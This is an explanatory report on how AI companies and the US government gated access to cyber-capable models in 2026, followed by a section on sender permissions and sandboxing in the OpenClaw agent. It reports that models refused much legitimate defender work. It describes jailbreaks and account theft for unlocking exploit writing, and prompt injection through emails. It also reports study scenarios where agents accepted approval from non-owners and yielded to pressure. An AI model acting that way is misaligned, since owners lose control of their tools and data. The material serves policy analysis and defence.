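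OpenAI set up a parallel programme for biology on 16 April. Its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind as a model for biology, drug discovery and medical research. At launch, only qualified organisations in the United States could use it. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, to get access an organisation had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments.

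By September, eligible organisations anywhere could apply. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate route for laboratories that need only the company's general models. Under its Rosalind Biodefense scheme, OpenAI also pays for some developers of disease detection and other public health tools to use GPT-Rosalind.

### The argument for defenders first

The case for these programmes is that a software maker can protect all its users by fixing a flaw once, if it finds the flaw before attackers do. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time without curing the disease. In a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, they helped develop the idea of "differential access", which means arranging access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers.

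That report recommended tighter access as models became more dangerous. Developers would promote low-risk tools widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the riskiest to everyone except a few defenders. Refusing everyone would be a mistake, because attackers might steal, build or download a similar model, and defenders would then face it unprepared. It also suggested small coalitions of "keystone defenders", organisations whose software many others depend on. Its examples included Apple and CrowdStrike, which both became Glasswing partners.

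The argument depends on how long attackers must wait for equally strong models. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, matter most here because account checks don't apply to them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate that they trail closed models by six to seven months in cyber ability. The UK AI Security Institute's tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For example, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's February model Opus 4.6 on a set of 70 tasks.

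The table applies these estimates to Mythos Preview. It counts the open-weight gaps from the April launch and Anthropic's forecast from June.

| Estimate | Who catches up | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6 to 12 months | Many other AI companies | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Epoch AI, 6 to 7 months | Open-weight models | October to November 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 4 to 7 months | Open-weight models | August to November 2026 |

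These dates are rough because a typical gap may not hold for one unusually strong model. They still suggest that Anthropic's forecast overestimated how much time defenders had, since freely available models could catch up before its earliest date. OpenAI moved much faster, announcing on 26 June, less than four weeks after the forecast, that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. Sol had safeguards, and in tests on two browsers it found parts of an attack but did not complete one unaided. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, three months after Glasswing began.

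That left little margin for repairs. Under the industry's usual rules, developers have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. A developer who received a report on the day Glasswing launched would have had until 6 July, three days before Sol's release. The deadline for a flaw reported a week later fell after the release.

Open-source maintainers could not finish in time at the rate Anthropic measured in May. Anthropic estimated that its scans had already found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. Even if maintainers had made all 75 repairs in the six and a half weeks since the launch, they were fixing about 12 flaws a week and would need more than six years to fix them all. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon and thought its count had missed some repairs. But even at ten times the pace, the work would take about seven and a half months, slightly longer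 than Epoch AI's gap.

Companies that own the code they scan can fix flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, fixed over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already publicly available. The head start therefore helps most when the organisation that finds a flaw can also fix it, and some of the benefit doesn't require a restricted model.

A repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A hospital that installs updates once a quarter would be exposed for much of the quarter.

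Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restricted access delays useful products, makes the developer's claims hard to check and separates those who have the best AI from those who don't. They also argue that access alone does little for hospitals, water companies and ports, which often lack the staff to use it. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install those tools. Their proposal would make the head start that early access gives defenders more useful, though training staff and testing tools could easily take longer than that head start.

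### Unauthorised access to Mythos

Access restrictions provide extra time only if they work. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the evidence consisted of documents, screenshots, a live demonstration and the account of a person familiar with the matter. The group reportedly used the access of one member, who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and guessed where Anthropic had put the new model. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, the group based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices from an earlier breach at another company.

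The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. That wording suggests that Anthropic may have learned of the access from Bloomberg. If so, its monitoring had missed two weeks of use. This would not be surprising, because the monitoring is designed to detect signs of misuse, and a contractor who tests models has reason to send them all kinds of requests.

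David Lindner, the head of security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". A calculation supports the general point. If n people have access and each has a chance q of leaking it in a year, deliberately or by losing a password, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^n

A programme can leak even if each partner is very reliable. If 100 people at each of 50 organisations have access, and each person has a one in 10,000 chance (q) of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. With 200 organisations, it is 86%.

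The route in April ran through Anthropic's own contractor, so stricter vetting of the partners would not have blocked it. When a provider approves an organisation, it trusts every employee and outside firm that can use the organisation's access, including people the provider has never checked. The same is true of the provider's own suppliers. To stop a contractor hired to evaluate one model from reaching another by guessing its location, a provider can give each person separate credentials that work only for particular models. OpenAI requires GPT-Rosalind customers to limit the model to approved users in managed environments, which addresses part of the problem, but the customer still has to enforce the rule on its own contractors.

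### The US government's part

On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to advanced models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers may give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The order also lets agencies help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access. It gives the government no veto over releases, and Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped them.

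Ten days later, the government used a different power. Citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version with safeguards that had recently been released to the public. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A rule based on nationality is hard to apply at short notice when a provider has never checked most customers' nationality.

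The order gave no details of the concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood someone had shown officials a jailbreak of Fable 5, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's side of the dispute. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. By August, Mythos 5 was back in use.

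OpenAI followed on 26 June, when it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a preview for trusted partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of partners at around 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback. The Next Web (2026) called the preview the first American launch of such a model under a government-managed access list. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

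The restriction ended within two weeks, after testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That is correct under the executive order, but the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat a request as optional.

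The administration finished its voluntary testing framework by early August. Agencies would measure a model's hacking ability against classified benchmarks, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* adds that the government cannot use the framework to delay a release. Only participating companies would see the details, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that nobody outside knew who the trusted partners would be. Keeping the tests secret may stop developers from training models to do well on them. Keeping the access rules secret is harder to justify, because an organisation that doesn't know the rules cannot try to meet them or challenge a refusal.

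### Who may defend themselves

By the summer, two companies and one government were deciding which organisations could use the strongest tools to protect themselves. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the government's approach an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Other critics told Roytburg and Nolan that without published criteria or appeals, officials could discriminate between companies. The same complaint applies to the AI companies, which can favour customers and business partners. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were large American firms, and a small foreign competitor had no obvious way to show that it deserved the same early access.

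OpenAI replies that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to use clear criteria and identity checks, automated over time, so that small organisations can qualify as easily as large ones. This approach fits its ordinary trusted access better than it fits GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller, more closely vetted group.

Anthropic defends Glasswing as a temporary measure. It suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over such work. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners in June, at most one in a thousand of that number. Partners can pass on some of the benefit, and Tolomia reports that large banks shared their findings with smaller banks that had no access.

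In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call both companies' programmes important but limited and want the federal government to lead a larger one. A federal programme could include hospitals and utilities that no AI company would choose first. It would also give more power to the government, whose secrecy the critics object to, so its value would depend on published rules and a right of appeal.

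In August, Anthropic began serving more defenders without having to decide whether to trust each one with direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a specific result, such as a list of flaws or a suggested repair. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could scan their own code this way immediately, and other security companies would build the model into their products. The 2025 report on differential access had proposed something similar for the most dangerous models, with the operator testing other organisations' defences for them. Users who cannot send prompts to the model have much less opportunity to use it in an attack, so the provider needs to know less about them. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker who has stolen the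 code. Researchers who need to test whether a flaw is exploitable still have to apply for direct access, which Anthropic reorganised into three tiers in October.

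## Verified tiers and account risk levels, September to December 2026

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was restricting accounts that looked dangerous, as it had in February, and reserving some abilities for approved customers, as it had since the spring. Both practices became more important with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

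OpenAI sold Astra to the public. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of approved organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow within days. How much cybersecurity help each of them could get depended on how OpenAI rated the account.

### Two refusal boundaries in one model

OpenAI turns on Astra's stricter refusal boundary, which covers most dual-use cybersecurity requests, for accounts it considers higher risk. For example, Astra would refuse to help these accounts with a program that scans a network for open connections, but it might help accounts on the standard boundary. Both groups use Astra, so they would get the same help with a spreadsheet.

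OpenAI's monitors also read more context for these accounts. For example, a request to make a script run quietly in the background looks ordinary by itself, but more suspicious if the same user asked an hour earlier how to get past a company's antivirus software. Astra has a similar stricter boundary for biology. With that boundary on, Astra's answers scored 0.977 out of 1 for safety in OpenAI's tests.

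In the earlier example, a developer who sent 2,000 messages a week lost the equivalent of 400 answers because of February's switch to a weaker model. Suppose the stricter boundary instead refuses 60 of those messages because they touch on security. The developer loses 60 answers, and the other 1,940 are as good as before. But a penetration tester who sends 2,000 messages and has 1,200 refused would have lost less with the weaker model. With these numbers, the boundary is worse for an honest user than the switch was once it refuses over 20% of their messages. Most people therefore lose less under the boundary, but security professionals lose more and have the most reason to apply for approval.

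The two methods also differ in what an attacker gains by getting past the safeguards. After a switch, an attacker who got past the monitors still had only the weaker model. With the stricter boundary, an attacker with a working jailbreak can use Astra's full ability, so the method depends on how well Astra resists jailbreaks. In an OpenAI test of Astra without its monitors, the model refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

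### How OpenAI assesses an account

OpenAI's examples of behaviour that can count against an account include repeated attempts to chain exploits together, repeated large-scale searches for flaws, and a pattern of requests that escalates towards harm. A hired tester might do all of these in an ordinary week.

OpenAI's system card does not give the full list of signals, their weights or the cut-off. It also leaves out how many accounts the stricter boundary affects, how long they stay on it and how often the assessment is wrong. OpenAI's leadership approved the launch based on a longer internal report, which the company keeps private partly because the details could help attackers.

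That is a fair reason to hide the cut-off, but the number of restricted accounts and the error rate would be of little use to an attacker. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the stricter boundary affects hundreds of accounts or hundreds of thousands. Users can't easily tell whether it applies to them, because a refusal looks much the same under both boundaries. After the February switch, they could see a different model name in the logs.

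### Six tiers

On 10 August, OpenAI divided its trusted access programme into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced work (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into frequent refusals from all the leading models. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.

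The first table compares how customers get into each tier. "Standard" is what OpenAI's customers have without approval.

| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Evidence | User limit | Review target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Standard | Code review, patching | No application | None | None | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | Organisations and adults | Identity or business checks, planned use | Not stated | Not stated |
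| Daybreak Red | Advanced security tests, vulnerability research | Businesses | Business checks, security skills, planned use | Not stated | Not stated |
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business checks, description of work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Also proof of a security programme, skills or past work | 75 | Two weeks, now longer |
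| Specialized | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Also authority to test such systems, and what Red Team Access blocks | 25 | None |

The second table shows what an approved customer gets and how they have to protect it.

| Tier | Models with fewer refusals | Login and key rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Standard | None | Ordinary |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Hardware security key for individuals |
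| Daybreak Red | Also GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber | Single sign-on, two or more proofs of identity |
| Defense | Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Two or more proofs of identity, new API keys every week |
| Red Team | Same as Defense | Also phishing-resistant login, company devices, limits on outgoing traffic, background checks |
| Specialized | Same as Defense | Also single sign-on, and malware protection on every device |

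Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and relaxes the safeguards further in higher tiers, while OpenAI's higher tier also adds models. To use OpenAI's strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, customers need another approval on top of Daybreak Red. When the model came out on 5 November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI was limiting it to a small number of customers because of the damage it could do in the wrong hands.

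OpenAI has changed its rules for Astra since the launch. On 1 September, it planned to start with a small group of testers and then open Astra's advanced security work to Daybreak Blue. By late November, Astra kept its standard safeguards under Blue unless the user belonged to an organisation approved for Red, according to OpenAI's help page. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red in every case. Most defenders with Blue must therefore choose between Astra with ordinary refusals and a weaker model, such as GPT-6 Sol, with fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

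### Retention and banned uses

Anthropic generally requires participants in its programme to let it keep their data for a time so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models may take part with zero data retention, but only for work on their own systems. Others may later be able to keep the records in storage they control. OpenAI treats approval and retention separately, so approval does not by itself give a customer zero retention. A customer that has zero retention and wants GPT-6 Cyber must first set up Private Safety Processing, the system OpenAI was testing in August.

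Some work is off limits at every tier. Anthropic bans the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also refuses any request with a stated malicious purpose, which mainly stops careless attackers. OpenAI bans work on systems the user has no permission to test.

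Both companies also restrict who can benefit from an approval. Daybreak customers may use it only for their own internal security work and may not resell access or build it into a product. A security firm approved by Anthropic needs a separate approval for each service it offers to clients, and those clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. If Anthropic met its targets, a new testing firm would wait two weeks for Red Team Access and about another week to use it for a client.

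### What approval changes

OpenAI has published figures for how often its models complete security tasks with and without Daybreak Blue. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, so they show what each tier permits but little about how customers use it.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
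| Red-teaming (imitating an attacker to test defences) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced cyber requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | Not given | 3.5% |

Both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws once they had Blue. The Astra figures come from the setup OpenAI tested for the launch, which most Blue customers did not have in November. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures are closer to what Blue customers get.

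The advanced requests involve work such as combining several exploits or getting round a login. Blue hardly changes the results for these requests, but Red does. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is available only with Red, completed 95% of them. OpenAI's examples include a request for a tool that gets past the Mac's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Websites use cookies to remember who has logged in, so a thief who has them may be able to enter accounts without a password. GPT-5.6 Cyber wrote the tool, but the older GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol even with Blue.

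OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Cyber to refuse less because security researchers had complained about its predecessor, which completed 57.3% of these requests. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said the new model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not completed after weeks of intermittent effort. His praise is weak evidence because he is a customer quoted in a launch announcement, but it fits the test results.

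### Why approved accounts are worth stealing

Suppose an attacker wants ten working exploits from Astra and every request has the same chance of success. An ordinary account, with a 2.4% success rate, would need about 417 requests and would get about 400 refusals and probably a ban. An approved account, with a 92% success rate, would need 11 requests, get one refusal, and look like any other defender's account. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which Blue customers can still use with fewer refusals, an ordinary account would need 200 requests and an approved account would need 11.

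OpenAI says that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee approval for GPT-6 Cyber, so an attacker can't simply buy access. The price is $100 per million tokens of output, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, which is little for a criminal who expects to steal millions. (A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word.) Astra's better resistance to jailbreaks also gives attackers who used to rely on them more reason to look for a stolen login to an approved account.

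OpenAI responded by tightening the login rules for individuals. In August it announced that they would need hardware security keys from 1 September, and it later gave existing users until 1 October. The secret that proves the owner's identity must stay on the key itself, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. When the owner registers a key, OpenAI checks signed information about the key's model, and it has declared two key models ineligible.

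To recover an account, an owner who has lost every way of signing in must enter a recovery key saved in advance and then wait 48 hours. OpenAI's support staff cannot skip the wait or reset the login, so a thief cannot get into the account by deceiving them. An owner who has also lost the recovery key may lose the account permanently. Users whose login no longer meets the rules can lose their approval, and must then fix the login, verify their identity again and reapply.

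These rules protect people who log in. Programs use API keys instead, and both companies try to limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. At OpenAI, an owner of the organisation must turn on Daybreak for a specific project, which can't be the default one. A thief who copied a key from the organisation's public chatbot would therefore still face the standard safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. Anthropic similarly ties access to a separate workspace, and every user must be specifically added to it.

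Anthropic currently lets Defense customers use API keys that expire within seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average, long enough to write many exploits. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept these keys. Programs will have to use a method such as Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity and receives a temporary credential, so there is no lasting key to steal. Anthropic's help page is inconsistent about Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants must replace API keys every seven days according to its list of requirements, but must turn them off according to its set-up instructions.

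The user limits also reduce risk. If each person has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a leak in a year, as assumed earlier, an organisation with 75 users has a 0.75% chance of at least one leak, and an organisation with 25 users has a 0.25% chance. Across 200 organisations, though, a limit of 75 users each would lower the earlier 86% chance of a leak only to 78%. If an organisation exceeds its limit, Anthropic cuts off access to all its workspaces until it removes someone.

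### What the evidence for approval measures

The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign got help by saying that they worked for a security firm. They would now need more than a claim. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show one of four things in its own name:

- authority to assign numbers in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of security teams
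- recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE list
- a recognised testing accreditation.

A smaller firm without any of these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two testers with certificates in offensive security, and provides a recent contract, test report or client reference. A company's own red team needs certificates, published research or a test report, along with proof of a serious security programme, such as an audit certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has run for a year.

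Most of this shows that the applicant can do the work, but skill makes an honest tester more useful and a dishonest one more dangerous. If it makes both legitimate work and attacks ten times as effective, B in the earlier threshold rule rises from 1 to 10 and H from 99 to 990, so the threshold stays at 1%. The provider still can't tell from the certificate how the applicant will use the skill.

Other evidence shows that the applicant has something to lose. Suppose a firm would lose $5 million in business if it were caught helping an attack, and the chance of being caught is 10%. Its expected loss is $500,000, so it has good reason to turn down a crime that pays less than that. For a company set up a year ago for $20,000, the expected loss at the same odds is only $2,000. Registration documents alone don't distinguish the two, but client references and a long public record help. None of this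 deters a state that can afford to lose a front company.

Credit for reporting a flaw comes closest to evidence of intent, because it shows that someone found a weakness and told the people who could fix it. AI has probably made it less informative. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 applicants are attackers, and that half of the honest applicants have such a credit. If 10% of the attackers also have one, the chance that an applicant with a credit is an attacker is 0.4%. If AI tools make flaws easier to find and 40% of the attackers earn a credit, the chance rises to 1.6%, which is above the threshold for a working exploit. A patient attacker could use a public model to find a minor bug in a neglected program, report it and list the credit on an application.

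As evidence of permission, Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm when they apply that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The help page describes no check on individual jobs. Several security requirements also rely on the customer's word. For example, an organisation attests that it checks its employees' backgrounds. These checks matter because an employee of an approved firm could misuse its access without the firm's knowledge.

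The requirements are still useful because many criminals would rather not give their name, their company's registration number and a dated client report to an AI company that works with the US government. Anthropic and the government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. The deterrent is strongest for people who fear being identified and weakest for insiders at approved organisations.

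### Who is left out

Individuals can get only the lower tiers. In August, OpenAI described both Blue and Red as open to approved individuals, but by late November only businesses could apply for Red, though some individuals had access as an exception. An independent researcher can join Blue and get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but needs an approved employer to get the same from Astra. Anthropic also limits individuals to Defense Access, which includes its strongest models but with tighter safeguards than the higher tiers.

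OpenAI's help page does not explain why individuals can't apply for Red. The company says it generally weighs identity, risk, the planned use and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. Anthropic describes Red Team Access as a tier for organisations whose core work is offensive security, and its requirements suggest a practical reason for excluding individuals, which is that someone working alone has no employer to run background checks, manage their devices or notice if they start behaving strangely. That person may still be one of the best researchers in the field. Bug bounty hunters often work alone, and they often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before companies pay them for reporting it.

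In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) makes a related complaint about open-source software. Large companies such as Mozilla and Cisco can use GPT-6 Cyber to check their own code, but they also depend on programs written by independent maintainers who have no security budget. He argues that vetting customers leaves those maintainers exposed when similar models become available to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both let maintainers apply for a lower tier as individuals, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects. These measures answer part of the complaint, but a maintainer who already has more reported flaws than they can fix may benefit more from those organisations' work than from a model with fewer refusals.

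Others lack access because of their location or paperwork. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI says it cannot approve people elsewhere under its current identity checks. OpenAI is also taking steps to keep out high-risk organisations and people in high-risk countries. A new testing firm with no accreditation and no flaws credited to it can't apply for Red Team Access until it is a year old. Anthropic's Team plan, which a small firm might otherwise choose, includes only Defense Access.

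Rejected applicants have few ways to contest the decision. At Anthropic they can reapply after seven days, and those who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some approved individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised but told them to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

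Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out in June that access to models had become a competitive advantage for security companies. The tiers make the criteria for access clearer than they were for Project Glasswing, at least at Anthropic, where a firm can see what is required and gather it. OpenAI's published criteria for Red are much vaguer, so a refused firm would struggle to know what to improve.

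### Misuse by approved users

In the documents describing these programmes, neither company reports how often approved users misuse their access. OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers such misuse, but the system card does not include the number of cases. Anthropic states that it may narrow or withdraw access when it sees violations, but the help page has no figures on how often it has done so. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can check whether approved users are safer than other users, or by how much.

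The companies may not know whether approved users are misusing their access. Refusals help providers notice suspicious requests, and approved users get fewer refusals. An approved red team also routinely asks for exploits, so its requests look like an attacker's even when it is following the rules. To find misuse, a reviewer would have to check which systems the team is attacking and whether it has permission.

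A provider could estimate the misuse rate by investigating a random sample of requests from approved users. If it finds no misuse among n requests, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that misuse is below 1%, the threshold in the working exploit example, would take about 300 requests with no misuse. The threshold for the unattended attack on a hardened system is 0.01%, which would take about 30,000, and someone would have to confirm for each request that the system's owner had agreed to the test.

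## Agents and their senders: sandboxes and tool permissions, 2025 to 2026

An access tier applies to the account that calls a model. When that account belongs to an AI agent that takes messages from many people, the provider may see only one customer, and whoever runs the agent has to decide what each person can make it do. That decision matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent may be able to read its owner's files, send messages in the owner's name and run commands on the owner's computer.

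OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people message through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Its Gateway program receives their messages, tracks each conversation (a session) and passes requests to a language model and its tools. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, attributes OpenClaw's popularity partly to its easy access to local files and messaging apps. IMDA also warns that the built-in security controls are limited, so users have to add their own.

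### One command from two senders

Suppose an owner runs OpenClaw on a home computer and has changed three settings so that other people's sessions run in a sandbox, each sender gets a separate session, and only the owner may run commands or change files. The owner and a stranger each send the agent a direct message on WhatsApp that reads "run the backup script".

The owner's phone number is on the list of approved senders, so the Gateway accepts the message and adds it to the agent's main session. It then works out which tools the model may use. OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes several layers of rules, which start with a general profile, such as one for coding, and add limits for particular models and senders. None of these rules stops the owner from running commands, so the model can call the tool that runs them. The main session is outside the sandbox, so the script runs directly on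 the owner's computer, where it can reach the files it needs to copy.

According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels by default reply to unknown senders with a pairing code and do not process the message. The message never reaches the model, so its wording makes no difference.

Suppose the stranger is a contractor and the owner approves the code. The same request then reaches the model, but in the contractor's own session, which has no tools for running commands or changing files. If the owner later lets the contractor run commands, those commands run inside the sandbox unless the owner separately lists the contractor for "elevated" access, which bypasses it.

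The three settings depend on one another. OpenClaw's *Access control* explains that all direct messages join the main session unless the owner chooses separate sessions. An owner who sandboxes every session except the main one, but forgets to give senders separate sessions, would therefore put the contractor's messages outside the sandbox and in the owner's private conversation. UNU's *From Laptop to Organization* describes the same danger in offices that share one copy of OpenClaw, where one user's conversations, files and API keys become visible to another.

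Owners can also make mistakes when setting tool rules. A rule that bans the "write" tool still allows a separate patching tool that can change files. If an owner sets rules for a sender on one agent, these replace the general rules for that sender even when left empty, so an empty entry could lift a ban.

OpenClaw does not claim that these settings protect mutually hostile users from one another. It advises owners to assume that everyone who can message an agent has the same power over its tools. If a whole Slack workspace can message an agent that holds sensitive files, any member might get it to send those files out. For senders who do not trust each other, OpenClaw recommends separate Gateways and credentials, ideally on separate computers.

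### Spoofed and confused identities

OpenClaw can recognise a sender by an account number, a phone number, a username or a display name. It recommends account numbers for granting extra tools, because people can change their names. It takes the sender's identity from the messaging app, not the message text, so writing "I am the owner" does not unlock any tools.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization*, summarise *Agents of Chaos*, a study that ran eleven attack scenarios against live agents. One scenario showed that an attacker can fake a display name. In another, an agent recognised that an action was drastic and asked for confirmation, but someone other than the owner gave it, and the agent failed to check whether that person was allowed to approve the action.

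In a third case, an agent told a user twelve times that it was done responding, then gave in to emotional pressure and started again. The agent could write a refusal but had no way to block the sender. Chen and colleagues propose that the software handling the agent's requests should block the sender when the agent makes such a statement. They acknowledge that the software might mistake a hesitant remark for a refusal and lock out a legitimate user.

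Even when a sender's identity is genuine, software can apply the sender's permissions in the wrong place. GitLab lists a flaw in OpenClaw's iMessage support that let people the owner had approved for direct messages also pass the check for group chats. Another advisory, Vulners' *OpenClaw's elevated allowFrom accepted broader identity signals than specified within sender-scoped authorization*, describes a flaw in the list of people allowed to bypass the sandbox. In some configurations, the list accepted looser evidence of identity than OpenClaw intended. Since the fix, the owner has to explicitly request matching on changeable details.

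When Chen and colleagues examined OpenClaw in March 2026, its tool rules distinguished only between the owner and everyone else, so a stranger on Telegram had the same tools as a trusted colleague on Slack. By October, the documentation described rules for individual senders.

### Trusted senders and untrusted content

Suppose the owner asks the agent to summarise an email from an unknown company, and it contains hidden instructions to the agent. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the model reads. The sender check passes because the owner did ask for the summary. The agent therefore needs one label for who made the request and another for who wrote each text it reads. The first should limit what the agent may do, and the second should keep it from following instructions in a stranger's text.

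OpenClaw partly separates control over who can start the agent from control over which surrounding messages the model sees, with a setting for each. By default, if the owner replies to a stranger's message in a group chat and asks the agent for help, the model also sees the stranger's message. The owner can limit the surrounding messages to those from approved authors, with or without an exception for a single message that someone has explicitly quoted.

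The strictest version of the filter would stop the agent from helping with a stranger's question even when the owner points to it. The filter also depends on who posted a message, so it would let through hostile text that an approved colleague copied from a website. A reputation score for the colleague would not catch this text either, because the colleague has done nothing wrong.

Chen and colleagues propose labels that stay attached to the text itself. The agent's own settings rank highest, followed by the owner's messages, messages from known people, outside material such as web pages, and text that a safety classifier has flagged as hostile. Under this proposal, text could not change anything at a higher level, so a web page could not rewrite the agent's rules, and a visitor could not fill the owner's stored memory with junk. OpenClaw already puts markers around outside text, but the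 model still reads that text, and in March 2026 nothing forced the model to respect the markers.

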